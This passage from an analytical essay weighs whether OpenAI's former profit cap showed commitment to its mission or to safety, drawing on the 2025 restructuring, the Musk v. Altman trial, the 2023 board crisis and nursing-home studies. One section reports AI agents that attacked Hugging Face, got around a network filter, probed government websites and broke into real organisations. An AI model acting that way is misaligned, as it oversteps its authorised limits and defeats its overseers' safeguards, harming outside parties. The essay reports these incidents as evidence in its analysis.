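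The simplest comparison uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time of the 2026 trial. If the capped claims had stayed at $275 billion, the nonprofit's residual would have been $577 billion. Its 26% stake is worth about $222 billion at that valuation, assuming later share sales have not diluted it. On these figures, the nonprofit lost $355 billion, or $361 billion counting its own capped claim of about $6 billion.

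This overstates the loss, partly because the caps were due to grow by 20% a year. The table below compares the 26% stake with the old terms, with the caps frozen and with five annual increases. It includes the nonprofit's own capped claim.

| Value of OpenAI | 26% of the shares | Old terms, caps frozen | Old terms, after five increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $15 billion |
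| $500 billion | $130 billion | $231 billion | At most $15 billion |
| $852 billion | $222 billion | $583 billion | $183 billion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9.3 trillion |

If OpenAI's value had stayed at $852 billion and it had paid everyone after the fifth increase, the nonprofit would have received more from a 26% stake than under the old terms. The claims of people who invested after early 2023 would have further reduced what it received under the old terms.

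The valuation also depends partly on the restructuring. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when buying shares with no limit on their returns, and they might have paid less, or invested elsewhere, if the caps had remained. With frozen caps, the nonprofit's stake would have been worth $222 billion if OpenAI had been worth about $491 billion. Removing the caps therefore left the nonprofit no worse off if it added at least $361 billion to the company's value. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps in place. The valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025 doesn't show this either, because investors already expected the caps to be removed.

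Uncertainty about OpenAI's future makes the old terms more attractive to the nonprofit, because its claim on the residual worked like an option. Suppose the company is equally likely to end up worth nothing or $1,704 billion, an average of $852 billion. With frozen caps, the nonprofit would receive either nothing or $1,435 billion, an average of about $718 billion. Its 26% stake would still be worth $222 billion on average.

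The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have received if the company became extremely successful, in exchange for more money if the company was only moderately successful. A charity might reasonably want that trade, since the $52 billion it could receive from moderate success would pay for a great deal of work. But the founders had justified the cap by the possibility of extreme success, which is when the charity loses the most from the trade.

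Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, forecast extreme profits and argued that a fair price would therefore have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The year before, when OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit's control, Weissman estimated that control alone was worth at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025). Since the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI could argue that it no longer had to pay for that control. Weissman would presumably disagree, because he thinks the control is illusory.

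OpenAI defended the exchange by pointing to the warrant, which it said left the Foundation "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. The claim is difficult to check because OpenAI did not publish how many shares the warrant provides. The warrant would have to almost double the nonprofit's holding to reach Mowshowitz's figure. OpenAI also had a more general argument, that a smaller share of a well-funded company could be worth more than a larger share of one that had run out of money. This is reasonable if the caps were preventing OpenAI from raising enough, and the terms of the 2024 and 2025 funding suggest that they were at least making it harder.

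### Who had the power and the motive to keep the cap?

A profit cap works only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. At OpenAI, most of the people with the power to keep the cap had reasons to allow its removal.

The nonprofit's board had the clearest authority to keep the cap, since it controlled the company. But when it fired Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, then left the board. Transformer describes the directors who approved the restructuring as people who largely deferred to Altman. Even an independent director might have approved it, though, if she thought the nonprofit could do more good with 26% of a richer company than with the residual profits of a poorer one.

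Investors had signed the agreements that contained the caps, but they had no reason to enforce a limit on their own returns. Microsoft's claim had been capped at $92 billion, not counting the annual increases, and the company received shares worth $135 billion. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 27% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $230 billion.

In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, as Fortune (2025) reported, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gained in ways unrelated to the cap. Previously, its access to OpenAI's technology would have ended if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, but the new deal extends its access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032.

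Employees may have had the most practical power, because in 2023 they had reversed a board decision by threatening to resign together. But they also held capped stakes, so removing the caps could make them richer. Some former employees signed the open letter opposing the restructuring, but they could no longer threaten to resign.

Many members of the public wanted the nonprofit to keep its claim, but none of them could enforce it. Their petitions and open letters could work only by influencing the attorneys general. That route had some value, since the attorneys general did obtain the change the campaigners most wanted, which was to leave the nonprofit in control.

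The attorneys general had legal power and a duty to use it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant all of humanity. In her announcement, Jennings said her review aimed to ensure that the safety mission took priority, that the nonprofit controlled the company and that the nonprofit was treated fairly. She did not mention preserving the cap.

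This may reflect how the law treats charities. A nonprofit can usually sell an asset for a fair price, and the residual was an asset, so 26% of the company might be adequate compensation for it. But anyone who had relied on the cap as evidence of OpenAI's motives was relying on its promise that investors' returns would stay limited. The attorneys general could enforce a fair exchange without enforcing that promise.

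They also had other interests to consider. The California memorandum opens with the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and the first commitment it lists is that the company will keep its headquarters there. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported experts' and advocates' concerns about the deal. An official who feared that a major employer might leave would have had a reason to settle, though this doesn't show that Bonta traded the charity's money for jobs.

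### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

Donors were the remaining possible enforcers. Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, was the only one who took OpenAI to trial. But he had a competing AI company, so OpenAI could argue that he was trying to harm a rival.

Musk tried to block the restructuring with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that remedy "extraordinary and rarely granted", and Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* says she seemed reluctant to undo the work of public officials. By the time the trial began in spring 2026, OpenAI had replaced the caps with shares. Musk wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) says he was reportedly seeking between $79 billion and $134 billion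 in damages.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late over his claims that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. For the same reason, it rejected his claim that Microsoft had helped them. The judge, who had to make the final decision, accepted the jury's finding the same day and formally adopted it in an order of 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary that cites the court record.

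On the verdict form, jurors had to answer the questions about timing first and skip the rest if they found that the claims were too late. They did find this, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The court neither approved the removal of the cap nor found that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoff dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury decided that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. Musk argued that he had only suspected wrongdoing at first, and compared this to thinking someone might steal a car. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that after the verdict he complained of "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet".

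Musk had just lost and was exaggerating, but time limits are a problem for anyone relying on a profit cap. The press did not report most of OpenAI's terms until January 2023, after all three cutoff dates. A cap may also take decades to affect anyone's returns. A donor who sues early may have little harm to show, while one who waits until the money is at stake may be too late to sue over the events she objects to. The cap's removal in 2025 might have given another donor a more recent event on which to base a claim, but no court has tested that.

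Musk said immediately that he would appeal. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the claims he had lost, because a party usually can't appeal part of a case while other parts remain undecided. Mondaq's commentary, written after 10 August, says she had not granted the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Reports of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit in summer 2026 concern a separate trade-secrets case that Musk's company xAI brought against OpenAI.

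Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims also remained unresolved. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge to mediate the whole dispute. A settlement could still change the terms between Musk and OpenAI, but the restructuring has become harder to reverse. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company had taken a first step towards selling shares to the public, which the removal of the caps had made easier. If it sells them, anyone who wanted to restore a cap would have to take unlimited returns away from the new shareholders too.

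### How the possibility of removal affects the signal

The reversal objection is that founders who expect to remove a profit cap later give up little by adopting one. The objection applies from the day they announce the cap, even if they never remove it.

In the earlier model, trust was worth 10, and a cap cost a mission-committed organisation 6 and a profit-focused one 15, so only the mission-committed one adopted it. If the profit-focused organisation thinks it has a 50% chance of removing the cap before the cap costs it anything, its expected cost falls from 15 to 7.5. That is less than the 10 it gains from being trusted, so it adopts the cap too, and an observer can no longer tell the two organisations apart.

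More generally, if the chance of removal is *p*, the cap costs the profit-focused organisation (1 − *p*) × 15. This falls below 10 once *p* is more than one-third, so a cap can fail as a signal even if its adopters think it will probably survive.

If removing the cap costs *c*, the organisation's expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 15 + *p* × *c*, where *p* is the chance of removal. When *p* is 50%, the cap again distinguishes the two types if *c* is at least 5.

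At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's nonprofit ended up with about 38% of what it would have held under frozen caps. Suppose a profit-focused founder expected a cap to cost her 15 if it stayed and 38% of that, or 5.7, if it was removed. With a 50% chance of removal, her expected cost would be about 10.4, just enough to deter her. With a 60% chance, it would be about 9.4, and she would adopt the cap. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it matters how strictly an attorney general treats the removal of a cap. Founders who expect to pay the charity nearly full value gain little from removing a cap, so their willingness to adopt one is better evidence of their motives.

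Glaeser and Shleifer's condition that a nonprofit founder must not be able to convert the organisation and keep the money also matters for incentives. In the earlier example with a product worth 58, a nonprofit founder, who valued a dollar of perquisites at 50 cents, put 4 units of effort into cutting costs and got a payoff of 9.

If she has a 50% chance of converting and taking the profit as cash, each dollar of profit is worth 75 cents to her on average. She then puts in 9 units of effort, so quality falls before any conversion. Customers who foresee this pay her 40 instead of 50, and her payoff is still 9. She gains from the possibility of conversion only if customers don't know about it. If they believe she can never convert, they keep paying 50, and her payoff rises to 16.5.

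Glaeser and Shleifer's condition rules out conversions like OpenAI's restructuring. Shareholders, including employees, can now take most of the money above the old caps. Altman reportedly did not receive shares, despite earlier reports that he would, so this objection applies less directly to him than to Brockman and other staff with large stakes.

It is harder to know what OpenAI's founders expected in 2019. The company openly reserved the right to update its structure, so observers could have seen from the start that the cap might be removed. The reservation does not show that the founders planned to remove it.

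### Is a promise kept for six years still evidence?

A defender of OpenAI could reply that the company kept its cap for more than six years. A purely cynical founder might have removed it much sooner, perhaps when ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. While it lasted, the cap may also have deterred some investors, and early employees accepted stakes with a limit on their value.

The reply has some merit, but six years overstates how long the promise of a fixed limit lasted. By January 2023, less than four years after the announcement, the terms for Microsoft, the largest investor, already included the 20% annual increase in its cap. From October 2024, OpenAI was accepting money on the condition that the caps be removed.

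More importantly, OpenAI had little reason to break its promise in the early years. It had no profits to distribute, so both types of organisation might well have kept the cap. OpenAI gave up the cap when it needed tens of billions of dollars from investors who wanted unlimited returns.

The observer who was 30% confident that an organisation was mission-committed became 63% confident when it adopted a cap. Suppose she thinks 90% of mission-committed organisations would keep the cap through the early years, compared with 80% of profit-focused ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the organisation keep it raises her confidence only to about 66%.

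Now suppose she thinks 40% of the remaining mission-committed organisations would remove the cap under strong financial pressure, compared with 90% of the profit-focused ones. When she sees the removal, her confidence falls to about 46%, which erases much of the trust she gained but still leaves her more confident than she was before the cap. On these assumptions, the defender is right that the cap was informative.

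The answer depends heavily on what share of profit-focused organisations she expected to adopt a cap. If she had believed that 60% would, her confidence would have risen only to 36% at the start, and the same later events would then have lowered it to about 22%, below where she began. An observer who thought in 2019 that OpenAI could easily remove its cap should have assumed something like this higher share, since a cap that is easy to remove appeals to more profit-focused organisations.

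She would also need to ask what share of committed organisations would have done what OpenAI did. OpenAI's leaders may have believed that falling behind for lack of money would harm the mission more than lifting the caps. A committed organisation could reason that way, so the example uses a figure of 40% for the share that would remove a cap under pressure. If the true figure is closer to 90%, removal is almost no evidence about motives. But then even an organisation that cares about its mission will probably abandon its cap when the money becomes important, so nobody should have counted on the cap to hold.

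## Does giving up profit show a commitment to safety?

Even a profit cap that nobody could loosen or remove would limit only what investors receive, not how much danger a company may create while earning the money. An observer who accepts that a cap shows a willingness to give up profit still needs a reason to think the same people will be careful.

### Sharing the gains and limiting the risk

A company that develops AI has to decide who receives the profits and how much risk to take in making them. It can share the profits generously and still take reckless risks, or keep them for its investors and be careful.

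| | Would delay a risky release | Would not delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Would give up extreme profits | Adopts a cap and is cautious | Adopts a cap and is reckless |
| Would keep extreme profits | Declines a cap and is cautious | Declines a cap and is reckless |

A profit cap can at best show an observer that a company is willing to give up profit, but safety depends on how cautious the company is. Rosenstock argues that a signal's meaning comes from how a community uses it, not only from what it literally denotes. A cap would therefore come to indicate caution only if cautious companies were the ones that adopted it.

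In the earlier example, seeing a profit cap raised the observer's confidence that the organisation was mission-committed from 30% to 63%. Suppose she thinks that 60% of mission-committed organisations would delay a risky release, and that 30% of profit-focused ones would too, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. The cap then more than doubles her confidence that the organisation would give up profit, but raises her estimate of the chance that it would delay only from 39% to 49%. If she thinks that just 40% of mission-committed organisations would delay, the cap raises that estimate from 33% to 36%.

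The lower figure is plausible because some founders want influence, or the credit for being first, much more than they want money. Suppose a researcher would pay 5 to avoid a cap and 50 to avoid a year's delay. If outsiders' trust is worth 10 to her, she will accept a cap to gain that trust but not a year's delay.

OpenAI's founders fought over control in 2017, according to Altman's testimony at the 2026 trial. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony that Musk wanted "total control" of any for-profit entity at the start and promised to reduce it later. Altman said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it to his children. Altman had a reason to describe Musk this way, since he was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. But Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman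 in 2023, also testified that Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

NPR's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he later turned down shares in OpenAI because the offer "felt like a bribe". He may have refused on principle, but in 2025 he bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The company's lawyers presented the bid as evidence that he was interested in control and competition, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Refusing shares was a small sacrifice for someone as rich as Musk, and it reveals little about how he would run an AI company.

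Altman's finances raise the same difficulty. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it began, and later gave employees equity interests worth a multiple of that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If his account is accurate, these gifts are better evidence of his willingness to give up money than the cap is. But someone willing to give up money may still resist oversight, and the directors who fired Altman complained about both his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

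#### Racing for the sake of safety

A sincere organisation may also take risks because it trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose a company thinks its AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company hurries, and 5% if it tests carefully. Hurrying gives it a 60% chance of finishing before its only rival, and careful testing lowers that to 40%. Whoever finishes first determines the outcome.

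| The company's choice | Total risk if the rival's system has a 30% chance of catastrophe | Total risk if the rival's system has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 18% | 10% |
| Test carefully | 20% | 8% |

If the company thinks its rival is much more dangerous, it minimises the total risk by hurrying. In this example, it will hurry whenever it thinks the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is above 20%. The calculation doesn't include profit, so a profit cap can't change the decision. Caring more about catastrophe wouldn't make the company slow down either, because it gives the company a stronger reason to win.

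The rival may reason the same way. If both companies are right about their own systems and wrong about each other's, they will both hurry, and the world will face a 10% risk instead of the 5% it would have faced if both had been careful.

OpenAI's founders had motives that could lead to this kind of reasoning. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started the company partly because they thought no one person should be in charge of AGI, and that he considered Google far ahead at the time. Musk complained in an email that OpenAI was not a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These remarks show that the founders had a reason to move fast that was unrelated to investors' returns, though they don't show that anyone at OpenAI cut corners to catch up.

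### Why a cap might still go with caution

Musk told the court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he made the more modest claim that for-profit status "creates some safety risk", and agreed that his own company, xAI, had that risk too.

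If the pursuit of profit adds some risk, limiting profit might remove part of it. Investors whose returns are capped have less to gain from a reckless gamble on enormous returns, though they may still want to reach the cap quickly. A company that limits profit may also attract staff who care about its mission and may object when it takes risks.

Some of OpenAI's staff cared enough to act against their financial interests. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He had already left OpenAI, so he had no job there to protect. Some of the twelve had moved to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so their motives may have been mixed.

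Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company's mission had attracted her. When she joined, people commonly discussed AGI and safety, but OpenAI gradually became "more like a product-focused organization", she said in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. It later dissolved Campbell's team too, and she resigned because she saw no other role in which she could do the work she wanted. A mission can draw cautious people to a company, but they may leave once the company stops giving them the work they want. The mission could also have drawn Campbell to a nonprofit that had no capped investors.

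A limit on profit can improve safety most directly through the people in charge. OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse a profitable product without breaching any duty to shareholders. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" because the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. Gadinis (2026) says in a lecture on corporate law and AI that such a legal form gives directors more freedom to choose but does not guarantee what they will choose. OpenAI's directors tried to use that freedom in November 2023.

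### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board voted 4–0 to fire Altman. It relied partly on a report in which Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AGI.

Some of the directors' complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. Helen Toner, a director from 2021, testified by video that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that Altman told the directors another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need its review (Local News Matters, 2026). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Asked whether he was telling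 the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026).

These lapses all happened while the profit cap was in force. Campbell did not think the unapproved release in India was very dangerous in itself, but she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need reliable procedures when its models became more powerful. Toner said the review process became "less slapdash" over time. The lapses show that a capped company can fail to follow its own safety procedures, but they don't show that OpenAI was unusually reckless.

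#### Microsoft's offer

By 18 November, the day after the firing, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing documents for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. More than 700 employees threatened to leave. The directors reinstated Altman five days after removing him.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In Luciano-Adams' report of the trial, she says the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

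Her explanation follows the same logic as a costly signal. Employees can threaten to resign without giving anything up, so a board may reasonably suspect a bluff, especially if resigning would leave them without a salary or colleagues. Microsoft's offer to employ the whole staff together removed most of what they would lose by resigning, so the directors had much less reason to think they were bluffing.

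Nadella gave a different reason for the offer. He said employees were already planning to leave, and he wanted to stop rival recruiters from hiring them one by one. He hoped to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft may have made the offer because people were threatening to leave, and the offer then made the threat more serious.

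If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, much of OpenAI's staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control and without the profit cap. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have voted to bring him back. Sutskever, who reversed his vote, said he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his decision "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

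The cap applied only to investments in OpenAI, but the people who made OpenAI valuable could leave. Microsoft also made money from OpenAI's technology outside the cap, so it had strong reasons to keep the team working regardless of the return on its investment.

During the crisis, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the head of OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors did not have enough power to act on the idea, but its similarity to the merger OpenAI had offered in 2019 suggests that they were willing to put the mission before investors' returns.

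#### The employees' shares

The firing also threatened a planned tender offer, in which outside investors led by the investment firm Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

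After Altman returned, OpenAI went ahead with the share sale at an $86 billion valuation and gave employees an extra month to take part, according to HRKatha. In April, investors had valued the company at about $28 billion. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million then would have sold for about $3 million. Any caps on employees' stakes therefore still let them gain a lot from Altman's return.

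Nobody can tell how many employees acted for this reason. Some were probably loyal to Altman or feared for the company, and others may have been angry that the board explained so little. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Still, OpenAI had made its employees investors, even though it had designed its structure to resist investors. Their shares gave them a common financial interest with Altman when the board needed their support.

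The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board can refuse profit. The directors were not voting on whether to give up a particular product or contract, and Hwang and Lund attribute the split mainly to personal conflicts. The directors also handled the firing badly in some ways. They did not let Altman or Brockman give their side first, and Nadella complained that he could not get a clear explanation of their reasons. A board that had prepared its case and explained it to the staff might have won.

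The episode did change who sat on the board. Nadella admitted that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. He proposed mostly general business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

Investors can also protect themselves in advance against directors who might sacrifice profit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "kill switch" at Anthropic that lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians of its mission. Fried and Reiter think both companies have a built-in conflict, because each raises billions of dollars from people who want profit and then lets others decide how much of it to give up.

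Even if OpenAI's board had succeeded in removing Sam Altman in 2023, that would have been evidence for nonprofit control more than for the cap. A company can have either without the other, and since 2025 OpenAI has had a controlling nonprofit but no cap.

### Holding back a product

Before the crisis, Toner and her co-authors had considered a different kind of sacrifice in a CSET brief on costly signals. They contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts that they criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have started. They interpreted Anthropic's restraint as a sign that the company was willing to avoid cutting corners, and classed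 what it gave up by waiting as an installment cost.

Holding back a product is more closely tied to the trait an observer cares about, because the company gives up money by being slow, and safety often requires delay. The researcher who would pay 5 to avoid a cap and 50 to avoid a year's delay would accept the cap but not the delay, so an observer could recognise her by offering her both. The company that races because it distrusts its rivals would also refuse the delay. A founder who wants to be rich but fears an accident might accept the delay and decline the cap, and an observer interested in safety would be right to trust her more than the researcher or the racing company.

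A company that delays releasing a product immediately starts to lose sales and publicity that it may never recover, whereas investors under a profit cap give up nothing until their returns reach the limit.

But outsiders find it harder to tell why a company waited. A chatbot might be unfinished, or the company might lack the computing power to serve the public. A start-up with few customers may lose little by waiting for a larger company to test the market. And a company can keep a model off the market while it trains a more powerful one, which delays its revenue without slowing the technology. A company that delays one product may also decide differently about the next.

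#### Altman's objection

Altman objected to the paper soon after CSET published it in October 2023. According to The New York Times, he wrote in an email to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI at the time. Altman thought the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. Toner testified that he told her he was "concerned about the content of the paper".

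The dispute soon turned to whether Toner should stay on the board. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested she resign, but that director denied saying so. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought the paper was only a pretext for removing Toner. In Gwern's view, her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently.

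If Gwern is right, the quarrel had little to do with what the paper said about safety. If Altman's stated concern was sincere, he valued OpenAI's reputation for safety and thought a director's criticism could damage it with a regulator. A chief executive who cared about safety might worry about that, but so would one who cared only about profit, since both benefit from lenient regulation. Altman's complaint is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's motives, although his alleged attempt to mislead other directors is more troubling.

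### Pauses by companies without a cap

In 2026, two companies without profit caps held back products or stopped training. On 7 April, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it had concluded that the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first.

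OpenAI's pauses followed a serious incident in July, when a large group of its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

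In another incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

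In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had also halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. That year, the company had also weakened its pledge to pause development, a change that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described as dropping a "veneer of safety".

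These decisions were expensive because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and both companies faced competitors that could keep training. But a company that cared only about money might also pause after its systems attacked another business, since a second attack could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a company is committed to safety, and thinks 90% of committed companies would pause after such an incident, compared with 75% of the others. If the company pauses, her confidence should rise only to about 55%.

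Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview may be somewhat better evidence, because the company based it on its own tests. If 60% of committed companies would have withheld the model, compared with 20% of the others, the same observer would become 75% confident. However, Anthropic had commercial reasons to restrict access. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release is good publicity, and a limited release reduces the risk of being blamed for an attack. An observer who thinks these reasons would have led half of the other companies to withhold the model should be only about 55% confident.

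Governments were also pressing the companies. The White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing their most advanced models. It was labelled "voluntary", but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, considered it mandatory in practice. In September, a US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and an FTC official confirmed that an inquiry into the leading laboratories had been under way for weeks.

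Nobody can isolate the effect of a profit cap, because there are so few cases and because incidents and regulators were putting pressure on companies at the same time. OpenAI skipped safety reviews in 2023, when it had a cap, and stopped training in 2026, when it had none. By then its models were far more capable and had caused real harm, so its history doesn't show that removing the cap made it more cautious. A fair comparison would need a similar company that still had a cap and faced the same incidents in the same months, and no such company existed.

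The cases still show that a cap is not enough to make a company follow its safety procedures, and that a company without a cap can give up revenue when it thinks a model is unsafe.

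## What have similar commitments shown in other industries?

Very few companies have adopted a profit cap like OpenAI's, so researchers can't compare a large group of capped companies with uncapped ones. But thousands of organisations have given up profit in other ways. Nonprofit nursing homes and hospitals can't pay profits to owners, some eBay sellers give part of their price to charity, and British community interest companies accept a legal limit on dividends. Studies of these organisations offer evidence on whether those that give up profit behave better, and whether customers and investors respond to it.

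### Do nonprofit nursing homes provide better care?

Nursing homes are a standard example of contract failure, because residents often can't judge their care or insist on better. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results dating from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies, and for-profit homes in only three. The remaining studies had less consistent results.

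The reviewers then pooled results for the four quality measures that studies reported most often. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two kinds of home.

| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Residents with pressure ulcers (odds) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints (odds) | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
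| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four favour nonprofits, but chance could explain the last two. The differences are modest for each resident but add up across a country. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites the reviewers' estimate that Americans would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home. It adds that two other systematic reviews also found poorer care in for-profit homes, though researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure a home's quality.

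*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in the results of compulsory inspections at all 10,168 German nursing homes, 41% of which were for-profit. The for-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories. They also charged about 10% less, so lower prices may explain some of the difference in quality.

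The main weakness of this research is that nobody assigned homes to be nonprofit or for-profit, so the better care could come from the kind of founder who chooses the nonprofit form. Whatever the cause, the nursing-home studies support using nonprofit status as a weak signal of quality when choosing a home, but they provide less evidence about how a limit on profit affects the people who accept it.

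### What happens when hospitals give up nonprofit status?

When a nonprofit hospital becomes a for-profit, researchers can observe the same hospital under both forms. Conversions used to be rare. The Harvard economist Cutler and a co-author counted 330 conversions among about 5,000 nonprofit hospitals between 1970 and 1995, or 7%.

HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) describes a study by Karen Joynt and colleagues that compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals became more profitable, but neither their death rates nor how often staff followed recommended procedures changed relative to the comparison group. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that the proportion of poor or minority patients did not change either,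 but notes that older research had generally linked conversions in the 1990s to higher mortality. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, called a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

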